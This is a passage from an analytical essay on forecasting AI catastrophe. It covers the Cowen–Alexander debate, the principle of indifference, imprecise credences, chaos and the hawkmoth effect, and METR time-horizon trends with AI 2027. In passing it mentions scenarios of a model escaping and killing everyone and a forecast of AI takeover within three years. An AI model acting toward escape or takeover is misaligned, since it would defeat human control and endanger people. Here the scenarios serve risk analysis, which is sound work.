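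He also explains that people who think about the question for a long time become pessimistic because they can easily describe destruction but struggle to see how a complicated world would hold together. He argues that the stable period most living Americans have known is ending anyway, and that since nobody can choose to stay in it, "we should take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduces the argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine, and he calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". His example is an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Having no idea what to expect from it would reassure nobody.

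Even if Cowen's historical premise is entirely right, his use of the word "specific" is a problem for his argument. It is very unlikely that a particular company's model will escape in a particular month and kill everyone with a particular virus. But a great many different stories end in extinction, and a great many end in survival, so not knowing which story will happen doesn't make extinction improbable. Similarly, any particular five-card poker hand has a probability of about one in 2.6 million, yet about 42% of hands contain exactly one pair.

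The objection about pessimism is better because it concerns the direction of the error. If long reflection makes people more pessimistic whether or not they have reason to be, we should distrust their pessimism. But this only undercuts the support for the forecast, so at most it returns us to the credence we had before.

Alexander considers three possible stronger versions of Cowen's argument. First, Cowen might mean that things hardly ever kill off humanity, so we should keep to that low rate unless we have strong evidence against it. Alexander answers with a competing rate from human evolution. Second, Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of very many possibilities. Third, he could mean that we should treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger exists. Alexander compares this last idea to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the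 new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Of the three, only the first gives any reasoning for its residual, and it is probably closest to Cowen's view. He expects a great deal of disruption, with the good considerably outweighing the bad, and has funded work on AI alignment. He says that anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", wars of religion included. Read charitably, he thinks that societies have done well by letting unpredictable technologies go ahead, and that this record is a better guide than any chain of reasoning about AI. That is a real argument for a low residual. He would have to defend the assumption that AI resembles past technologies in the ways that matter, but critics can dispute that assumption with evidence.

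Cowen could also be read charitably as giving advice about action. If the quiet period is over in any case, the alternative to American AI may be Chinese AI, and a person could prefer the former while thinking both dangerous. But whether the benefits of AI justify the risk still depends on how large the risk is. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. Few of the benefits Cowen lists would make up for that, though they might easily make up for one chance in ten thousand, so Cowen needs at least an upper limit. According to the summary in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued in a May discussion with the podcaster Russ Roberts that the worriers must make a more convincing case and that the risk is "far from certain". That description also fits Alexander's estimate, which makes survival about twice as likely as extinction.

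### Why counting possibilities fails

The second of Alexander's readings involves a tempting mistake, which is to estimate the danger by counting stories. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. If they kill everybody in only one of a hundred such stories, the danger seems to be 1%. But anyone could halve that estimate by inventing another hundred harmless stories.

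The trick also works in reverse. If nine stories are harmless and one is deadly, weighting them equally puts the danger at 10%. Splitting the deadly story into eleven, according to the weapon the aliens use, makes eleven of the twenty stories deadly and raises the danger to 55%, even though no one has learned anything about aliens.

This is a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* explains it with a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that the next one has a side of 1 cm or less? The answer is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes, because a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has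 a volume of 8.

A forecaster can face the same puzzle. Suppose we know only that some AI system will arrive within twenty years, and that the computing power available to its builders doubles every year. If we spread our credence evenly over the years, there is a 50% chance that it arrives in the first ten. If we spread it evenly over the amounts of computing power it might need, the chance is about one in a thousand.

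Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has this flaw too. If we have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he says, we should give it 50%, and anyone with a different number is relying on something besides uncertainty. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, from the philosopher John Norton's course at the University of Pittsburgh, applies that rule to a thing of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, so red gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total can't exceed 1.

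The same happens with AI. It could kill everyone this century, leave people rich and in charge, or stall before doing much of anything. Each of these either happens or doesn't, but they exclude one another, so they can't all get 50%, and uncertainty alone is no reason to give 50% to one rather than another. Alexander rejected the list of a hundred stories because its author had chosen how to divide up the future, but dividing it into "extinction" and "everything else" is also a choice.

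His 33% doesn't come from this rule. He says he has thought about the question a lot, and he uses the 50% mainly to challenge Cowen to give reasons for calling extinction "distant". That challenge is a good one, and it applies equally to anyone who says 50% only because the outcome is unknown.

### Is it legitimate to refuse a single number?

If uncertainty by itself supports neither 1% nor 50%, it may be more honest to give no single figure. Many philosophers allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), by Seamus Bradley, describes a person's belief as a committee whose members each hold a precise probability. If the members' probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.6, the person's credence is that whole range.

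One reason to use a range of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show whether the evidence is balanced or missing. If a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, we have good grounds for a probability of 0.5. A precise credence would probably also be 0.5 for an untossed coin that may be biased either way, although we know far less about it. In Adam Elga's example, a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems made up.

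Defenders of precise credences reply that the two coins differ in how easily new evidence would change our view of them. One more head hardly changes our view of the familiar coin, but should change our view of the unfamiliar one a lot. That is part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin when both credences are 0.5.

Imprecise credence fits the worked example well. Suppose the reader can't choose between a residual of 0.02 and one of 0.40 and keeps the whole range. When the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, the total probability runs from 0.244 to 0.32. If criticism lowers that chance to 40%, the range widens at both ends, running from 0.132 to 0.36. A skeptic who sincerely says "nobody knows" should report the whole of this wider range, not just its lower end.

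A very wide range of credences causes a problem called belief inertia. Suppose someone's credence in a fire covers everything from 0 to 1, and then an alarm sounds that is 200 times as likely with a fire as without one. The alarm raises every credence strictly between 0 and 1, but credences that started closer to 0 rise to replace the ones that moved, so the range is still 0 to 1. A critic with the same range of credences about an AI catastrophe could see many warning signs without becoming more worried, or decades of safety without becoming less worried.

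The usual remedy is to start with a slightly narrower range. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, the same alarm raises the lower end to about 0.67. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats inertia as a more general threat, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences escapes it, and also offers a solution to van Fraassen's factory problem. Even if Bradley is right, the critic has to rule something out to be able to learn, and a range of 1% to 99% is already a claim about the risk, though a weak one.

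Evidence can also widen a range. Roger White imagines a claim about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and covers the heads and tails markings. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, and since you have no idea whether it is, your credence in heads spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. White took this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credence, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories also allows people to lose opinions as they gain evidence.

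Someone can go further and suspend judgement, refusing to bet on either side at any odds. This makes sense when the evidence is thin and no decision is needed yet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the AI debate with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, objects that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. They have to, because doing nothing is also one of the options they must weigh. The objection is strong against people who refuse to consider any probabilities and weaker against people who offer a range, although deciding what to do based on a range is also hard.

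The AI researcher Richard Ngo defends a related practice in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post from April 2023. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainty, and Ngo uses "Knightian uncertainty" loosely for the gaps in our picture of the world that we can't account for directly. People who follow "Knightian norms" adjust for these gaps before reporting an estimate, while others report what their picture implies. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 20%, because imagination is a poor guide to the subject. Two centuries ago, for instance, somebody asked to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have said computer science.

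According to Ngo, people who follow different norms misunderstand each other. One person says "90% doom" to mean that they see hardly any paths to survival. Another hears a claim to superhuman foresight and replies that nobody can predict the future that well, so they never discuss the reasons behind the forecast. Ngo recommends saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which people can discuss without first agreeing on how much to distrust everyone's picture of the future. The advice is sensible, though a commenter on the post doubts that it would settle much with Cowen, whose disagreement is about how to reason under such uncertainty.

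Ngo thinks the best way to report a belief under these norms is in three parts, for example 50% true, 10% false and 40% Knightian. He admits that people, including himself, often round this to 50% true and 50% false, adding the unknown part to whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof, and he calls this habit unprincipled. Suppose the figures are for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone with this habit would put the probability of a catastrophe at 50% when that claim bears the burden of proof, but would put the probability of avoiding one at only 10% when the burden is reversed. In the formula, counting the whole unknown part as safe means setting the residual to zero.

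Other commenters question the unknown part itself. One accepts an appeal to Knightian uncertainty only if it comes with a reason why this topic in particular can't be predicted, and only from people who are equally cautious about similar topics. To decide how much to allow, Ngo would look at the kind of evidence behind a view, such as how long its holder has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. Such evidence can help set P(A) but has less bearing on the residual.

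Another commenter is more pessimistic because it is hard to predict when and how advanced AI will arrive. The commenter argues that engineers will struggle to make a system safe if they can't foresee when it will acquire a dangerous ability. If that is right, unpredictability weakens the forecaster's argument but also raises the remaining probability of catastrophe, so a skeptic who stresses it may be giving people more reason to worry.

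## Does nonlinearity make long-range forecasts worthless?

A skeptic who says that nobody can extrapolate a process like AI development may add that the process is nonlinear. A process is linear if doubling its starting state doubles every later state. The growth of a savings account at a fixed interest rate is linear in this sense, even though the balance curves upward on a graph. If a forecaster misjudges the opening balance by 1%, the forecast will still be off by 1% thirty years later. In a nonlinear process, effects are not proportional to causes. For instance, doubling the number of fish in a crowded pond does not double the number of surviving young.

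The orbits of the planets are nonlinear, as are epidemics, economies and the weather, yet astronomers predict the orbits centuries ahead. So knowing that a system is nonlinear isn't enough to judge a forecast of it. We also need to know how fast errors grow and whether they affect what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### How small errors grow

The standard illustration is the logistic map, a simple equation for a population that breeds fast and runs out of room. Let r be the number of fish in a pond as a share of the most it could hold. Then

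next week's r = 4 × r × (1 − r)

A pond that is 30% full this week will be 84% full next week, because 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. A pond that is 99% full will crash to about 4%. Suppose the pond starts at 0.3000, but somebody measures it as 0.3001.

| Week | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
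| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 | 0.0338 |
| 11 | 0.1661 | 0.0381 | 0.1281 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |

By week 12 the prediction is useless. This is sensitivity to initial conditions, or the butterfly effect, and processes that have it are called chaotic. The gap shrinks in some weeks, but on average it doubles every week until it is about as large as the pond allows. Mathematicians measure this growth by the Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72. For this pond it is about 1.4 weeks. The limit of prediction is roughly

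time limit = Lyapunov time × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If we can tolerate an error of 0.1 and start with an error of 0.0001, we can forecast about ten weeks ahead. Measuring the fish a thousand times more accurately would add only about ten more weeks.

Forecasters can still give probabilities beyond that limit. They run the equation from many starting values that fit their measurements and count how often each result comes up. Weather services do much the same when they give a 30% chance of rain. If the equation is right, these probabilities become vaguer with time but remain reliable.

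### When the equation is slightly wrong

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a slightly wrong equation is a worse problem than a slightly wrong measurement. They adapt Pierre-Simon Laplace's thought experiment about a demon that knows the exact state of the world and its true laws, and can calculate anything. In their version, the demon has two apprentices who calculate just as well. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation for how a pond's fish population changes, but can measure the population only approximately. The Freshman has the same rough measurements, and his equation is also slightly wrong. The error in his equation is called structural model error, a difference between a model's equations and the real dynamics.

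The Freshman uses the logistic map. The true equation is

next week's r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two curves almost coincide on a graph. The largest difference over a single week is 0.005, at r = 0.853, where the Freshman predicts 0.5003 and the right answer is 0.4953. He assumes a nearly correct equation will give nearly correct probabilities.

To test this, Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 possible starting values close to the true one and ran both equations from all of them. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and counted how many runs landed in each. The apprentices' forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the Senior Apprentice's forecast still gave a reasonable probability to what happened, while the Freshman was confident of things that did not happen. They repeated the exercise from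 2,048 random starting points, and the Freshman's eight-week forecast agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, it was about as bad as in the first example.

Perfect measurement wouldn't make the forecaster's week 10 prediction reliable. Starting from exactly 0.3, the two equations give 0.32 and 0.35 for week 6, but 0.04 and 0.35 for week 10.

The Freshman then opens a casino where people bet on which bin the pond will be in four weeks later, when his forecasts still look good. He sets the odds from his own probabilities, so if he gives a bin a 1% chance, he pays £100 for every £1 bet on it. If the true chance is 5%, a gambler who keeps betting £1 on it gets back £5 per bet on average. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and no information that the Freshman lacks. Each always stakes a tenth of her money on bins whose chance, according to the Freshman, falls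 within a particular range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their original money and two are broke. Frigg and colleagues also gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 starting points. It failed within a few rounds in most runs and never lasted beyond 40.

In Frigg and colleagues' example, the Freshman can keep his model and still avoid ruin by refusing to offer long odds on anything. If he treats every event as having at least a 20% chance, even when his model gives a lower figure, none of the nine gamblers makes money from him. If the model gives an event a 95% chance, that figure stays the same, but the chance of the event not happening rises from 5% to 20%. The two now add up to 115%, so they aren't ordinary probabilities, and Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with them. The adjustment raises the chance of anything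 the model puts below 20%, whether that is a catastrophe or an escape from one.

### Do other models behave like the pond?

Almost every scientific model is slightly wrong, and most of the interesting ones are nonlinear. Frigg and colleagues think that if a nonlinear model has "only the slightest" structural error, this compromises its ability to give useful probabilities. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect.

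The pond is only one example, so Frigg and colleagues base their general claim on a mathematical property called structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equation changes its behaviour only a little. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems have no close approximation that is structurally stable. Frigg and colleagues infer that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model must first argue that the model is stable, rather than presume it. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that the probability forecasts of slightly different models will generally diverge.

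Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, think this claims far too much, because structural stability is an extremely demanding property. A system lacks it if even one of the systems arbitrarily close to it behaves in a qualitatively different way. The difference doesn't have to be large, appear soon, or occur in most of the neighbouring systems. By contrast, sensitivity to initial conditions in its usual, strong form means that nearly all small measurement errors grow quickly. The paper gives the solar system as an example of something that lacks structural stability but that astronomers predict very well.

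They also say the pond can't illustrate a lack of structural stability. The usual definition applies only to equations that can be run backwards, and the logistic map can't be, because a pond that is 84% full this week may have been either 30% or 70% full last week.

Nabergall and colleagues prove two theorems about what it means for one equation to be close to another. Frigg and colleagues measured closeness by the largest difference after a single week. The first theorem is that you can take any equation for a quantity that stays within fixed limits, mix in a small enough amount of any other such function, and keep the one-week difference as small as you like. The equations close to the logistic map are therefore extremely varied. Some soon diverge from it and others, according to Nabergall and colleagues, never do, so it isn't surprising that someone could find one that diverges. The second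 theorem is that there are infinitely many polynomials (sums of powers of r, each multiplied by some number) in which none of the multipliers is small but the total is almost zero whenever r is between 0 and 1. Adding one of these to an equation drastically changes how it is written but barely changes next week's prediction.

The theorems show that the one-week test is very lenient, but they don't refute the pond example. Nabergall and colleagues plot the difference between the apprentices' equations for values of r from −2 to 3 to show that it is large. But a pond can't contain a negative number of fish or more than it can hold, so only values from 0 to 1 are possible. In that range, even the slopes of the two curves differ by at most 0.08, and the steepest slope is 4. The equations are therefore similar for every possible population, yet their forecasts diverge within eight weeks.

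Neither side can calculate how often this happens elsewhere, because there is no natural way to say what proportion of all possible models has some property. The same difficulty came up with the cube factory. Frigg and colleagues use it to argue against handling structural error by averaging over every possible model. Nabergall and colleagues use it against the claim that most models close to the truth give misleading forecasts, but it also counts against their own description of the pond as "highly atypical".

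Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They now claim that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, then structural error limits, in principle, how well the model can supply useful probabilities. That is easier to defend than a claim about every nonlinear model, but a critic who wants to use it against a particular forecast needs to show that the forecast's model is structurally unstable. The 2014 paper makes instability the default assumption, which would remove the need for this step, but Smale's theorem is rather weak support for that assumption. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, explains that the theorem guarantees that some systems have no stable approximation but leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models.

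The two sides disagree less about actual cases. Lam notes that both accept that structural error is sometimes a serious problem. Nabergall and colleagues themselves give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the European weather model predicted very accurately that the storm would strike New York, while the American model sent it out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than any uncertainty about the starting conditions. They also say that errors in weather forecasts generally grow mainly because of structural error, and that forecasts have improved so fast partly because meteorologists can correct a model. They think the only way to find out whether a model is dangerously sensitive is to examine the evidence for that model.

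Bschir and Braunack-Mayer make a similar argument in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*. They think Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for dealing with uncertainty about models, but agree that climate models have serious limits.

### Paths, averages and outcomes

When a process is chaotic, its path, meaning its state on each date, is the first thing to become unpredictable. For example, nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on 14 July next year. But a forecaster may only be interested in the average over many dates, or in where the process finally ends up, and these can be much easier to predict.

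Weather is the usual example of a system whose path is unpredictable but whose average, the climate, can be predicted. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, describes climate as the statistics of weather and says that chaos will eventually "kill a weather forecast" without necessarily preventing a prediction of the climate. The pond's long-run statistics are also predictable. Whether it starts at 0.3000, 0.3001 or almost any other level, it will be less than 10% full in about a fifth of all weeks and half full on average.

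Winsberg and the philosopher William Goodwin made this point against the hawkmoth argument. They argued that climate projections estimate how averages will change if, for example, people emit more carbon dioxide, and don't start from today's weather. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the pond example as an argument by analogy, which weakens wherever the pond differs from the models people use.

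Frigg and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They ran their apprentices' forecasts for longer and found that by weeks 16 and 32 the two had become similar again, because both were settling into the pond's long-run pattern. They warn that this needn't happen in general. A long-run average doesn't depend on where the process started, but it may depend on the equation, and two similar equations can have different averages. The climate is also changing, so it has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

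Whether nonlinearity makes a forecast worthless depends largely on how detailed an average the forecaster wants. Frigg and colleagues mainly criticized a set of British projections that included the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They insisted that they weren't questioning the reality of man-made climate change, which basic physics and observation support. In a 2017 draft of their reply, Nabergall and colleagues object that the argument isn't precise enough to discredit the London forecast without discrediting the rest. If any structural error makes any nonlinear model useless, then a coarse forecast for the end of the decade is as useless as a detailed one for the end of the century.

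They add that climate scientists need models even to work out how much of the warming is due to people. That is true, but some of the evidence for concern about the climate doesn't depend on global climate models, so doubts about those models are no reason to doubt it. Betz, in *Chaos, Plurality, and Model Metrics in Climate Science*, lists such findings, including that there is more carbon dioxide in the air than at any time in at least 650,000 years.

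The third kind of forecast is about an outcome that many paths lead to. Suppose the fish breed half as fast, so that the 4 in the pond equation becomes a 2. The equation is still nonlinear. From a start of 0.1, the population goes to 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.49 and then 0.50, where it stays. From 0.3 it reaches 0.50 even sooner. Any start between 0 and 1 ends there, so measurement errors shrink, and a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the current population can predict next year's almost perfectly.

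An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is chaotic. Suppose the fish in the fast-breeding pond die out if they ever fall below 1% of capacity. In the table, the pond that started at 0.3001 drops to 0.0096 in week 10, so its fish are dead by then, while the pond that started at 0.3000 stays above that threshold for more than 30 weeks. Nobody with ordinary measurements could tell the ponds apart at the start or say when either population would collapse. But from a typical starting point, the chance of extinction is about 86% within a year and 98% within two.

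Similarly, the Freshman's 2,048 casinos each had a different history, driven by a chaotic pond, but all of them went bankrupt. Anyone who had watched a few dozen fail could have forecast that the next one would fail too, even if they couldn't predict any of its bets.

A catastrophe forecast is usually about whether something will happen by a deadline. Christiano's, for example, is about a takeover within three years, by whatever route. He doesn't need to know which company's system will be involved, just as the pond's forecaster doesn't need to know the fatal week. But a deadline brings back some of the sensitivity to starting conditions. In the fast-breeding pond, small differences at the start greatly affect whether the fish survive the first ten weeks but have very little effect on whether they survive five years. So nonlinearity may be a good objection to a forecaster's date but a poor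 one to the forecast that the catastrophe will happen eventually. Even against the date, the objection works only if the details of the path decide the outcome by then, and a critic would have to argue that they do in the case of AI.

### When is nonlinearity a good objection?

In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Dethier (2021) argues that both sides of the hawkmoth dispute have paid too much attention to chaos. Knowing that a process is chaotic isn't enough to tell us whether an error matters, because that depends on what we want to know. Error growth spoils a prediction only if the errors start out small relative to the precision we need and become large relative to it within the period of the prediction.

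His example is the solar system, which is chaotic with a Lyapunov time of about five million years, so measurement errors hardly grow over a century. Structural error hardly matters either. Newton's theory of gravitation is wrong about Mercury, but a Newtonian prediction of the planet's position a hundred years from now will miss by only about one fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon. That is accurate enough for finding Mercury in the sky, though not for testing theories of gravity.

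So a critic who relies on nonlinearity must first show that the forecast extends past the limit of prediction, which takes at least a rough idea of how fast errors grow. The pond in the table and the planets are both nonlinear systems, but the limit is about ten weeks for the pond and millions of years for the planets. Meteorologists can estimate the limit for weather by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI development, so it is hard to say whether three years is too far ahead.

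The critic also needs to show that the particular quantity in the forecast is sensitive. Dethier suggests asking whether a conclusion is "safe", meaning that the evidence would support it about as well under other fairly likely assumptions. If a thermometer reads −5°C, it's safe to conclude that it is freezing outside, because the conclusion would hold even if the thermometer were a little inaccurate. At −1°C the conclusion is less safe.

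He also gives an example from the history of physics. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, as Kepler said, then with a few other assumptions it follows that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. If the Sun is at the centre of the ellipse instead, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. Seventeenth-century instruments made it almost impossible to tell these orbits apart, so Kepler's ellipse was very poor evidence for the inverse-square law. It was still good evidence that the pull depends on distance in some way. How well a model supports a conclusion therefore depends on which conclusion is drawn. Lam reaches a similar view about climate models. He thinks people can use a model that isn't structurally stable as a whole, provided the specific prediction is stable enough for its purpose.

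A catastrophe may well be the quantity that is sensitive to small differences between models. Nabergall and colleagues report that some climate models predict a massive collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, while others that treat ocean mixing similarly, though not identically, do not. Someone who trusted only one of these models could be badly wrong about the collapse. This disagreement gives a skeptic a specific and strong objection to any confident forecast about those currents.

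Finally, the error has to be large enough to change what we should believe or do. Whether it is depends partly on how confident the forecaster was. A modest error in the model could seriously weaken the case for a 99% chance of catastrophe. But a forecaster who says "something like a coin flip" has already admitted that things could turn out differently, so a critic needs more than that observation to bring the figure down to 5%.

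Dethier thinks that sensitivity to small errors in a model's equations, known as the hawkmoth effect, is more useful for explaining known failures than for finding new ones. Climate scientists know from comparing their models with observations that local projections are poor, and the hawkmoth effect may explain why they will stay that way. He doesn't think it gives us a reason to lose confidence in results that have held up well in such tests. On that view, a skeptic about long-range AI forecasts would do better to look for cases where similar forecasts have gone wrong than to argue from the mathematics of chaos.

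Even when an objection from nonlinearity meets all these conditions, it doesn't show whether the danger is larger or smaller than forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses the fast-breeding equation and predicts that the fish will die out, but the true multiplier is 2 and the population settles safely at half the pond's capacity. She has overstated the danger. If another forecaster uses a multiplier of 2 when the true one is 4, she will predict a stable population when the fish will almost certainly die out within two years. Both forecasters used nonlinear equations, but their errors ran in opposite directions. Real models have also understated danger. The American model predicted that Sandy would go out to sea, and atmospheric models that left out the chemistry on polar clouds could not have predicted the ozone hole. The direction of the error depends on what the modeller left out, as with the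 lithium missing from the Castle Bravo calculation.

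## When several curves fit the same AI data, what may a critic conclude?

Many arguments about extrapolating AI progress concern one graph, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It plots the length of the software tasks that each new model can complete against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the length has grown roughly exponentially. In 2025, *AI 2027* extended the graph to estimate when AI would overtake human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) criticized the forecasting model in detail and declined to build another. METR has since published many more measurements, which rule out some ways of extending the graph.

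### What METR measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as of August 2025.

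METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. Nor does it mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

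METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, though the whole trend rested on 11 models.

### How *AI 2027* got from a trend to a date

The forecasters tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Eli Lifland, who built the model with Nikola Jurkovic, explains the term in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI is a superhuman coder if an AI company would be just as happy to have it as to have thirty copies of each of its programmers, all working thirty times as fast.

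Each forecaster chose an 80% horizon that would indicate such an AI. Jurkovic chose a month and a half and Lifland ten years, which is 80 times as long. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40 to 45% probability to exponential growth, about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the rest to slower growth. Then they shortened the wait on every curve, because better AI would speed up AI research. They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counted how often each date came up.

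AI 2027's preferred method added separate guesses for obstacles that METR's tasks leave out, such as working with very large programs, but it relied on the same curves for much of the forecast. AI 2027 didn't present 2027 as certain, and Lifland says the team saw it as one of the most likely years.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. A logistic curve starts in the same way but flattens as it approaches a ceiling. If the two start out together, then at any later date

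logistic = exponential ÷ (1 + exponential ÷ ceiling)

When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth. Suppose that horizons have been doubling every four months but can never exceed 10 hours. When the logistic reaches 1 hour, the exponential is at 1 hour 7 minutes. About a year later, the logistic reaches 5 hours and the exponential 10. After two more years, the exponential has passed 600 hours, while the logistic is just under 10.

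A gap of 10% is far too small to detect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If METR's human times were all off by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

A critic can fairly say that exponential growth so far doesn't rule out a ceiling. But the critic can't use the same data to say where a ceiling is, or that one is near, because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR declines to fit a logistic curve for this reason.

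The *AI 2027* forecasters met this problem with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. When titotal fitted a logistic curve to the scores, its ceiling was so low that AI had almost reached it. titotal didn't believe this, and Lifland pointed out that the fitted ceiling was about half the score of METR's own reference solutions. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above the 1.5 they estimated for the best human. If they had assumed 1.4, their curve would never have reached the best human's score. They relied on judgement for the ceiling and also for the date they used, since titotal found that their simulation used their own estimates instead of the fitted curve.

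### A curve that reaches infinity from anywhere

titotal's most serious objection is to the superexponential curve. Call the first doubling time T0, and let each doubling take a fraction α less time than the last. The doublings then take T0, T0 × (1 − α), T0 × (1 − α)² and so on. Although there are infinitely many of them, their total length is finite:

T0 + T0 × (1 − α) + T0 × (1 − α)² + … = T0 ÷ α

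If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon doubles infinitely many times in 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether AI begins with tasks of an hour or of a millisecond.

The table applies this to the two forecasters' thresholds, with a year counted as 2,000 working hours and the extra speed-up from AI research left out.

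| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to Jurkovic's threshold (250 hours) | Months to Lifland's threshold (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | always 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | always 4.5 months | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10% shorter each time | 44.6 | 44.8 |

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tried something similar with the forecasters' own code, replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, even though current ability is supposed to be the main evidence for the forecast.

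titotal concedes that a curve can break down eventually and still be a decent approximation for a few years. But the forecasters then need good reasons for choosing it, and titotal found their reasons weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument. Another was that progress had sped up since 2024, which could equally mean a one-off gain or a new, faster exponential.

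A better argument was that long tasks need few skills beyond those needed for slightly shorter ones. The forecasters guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because there are many more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Later evidence on shorter tasks goes against the forecasters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't test the guess about weeks and years, but it means that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps for AI.

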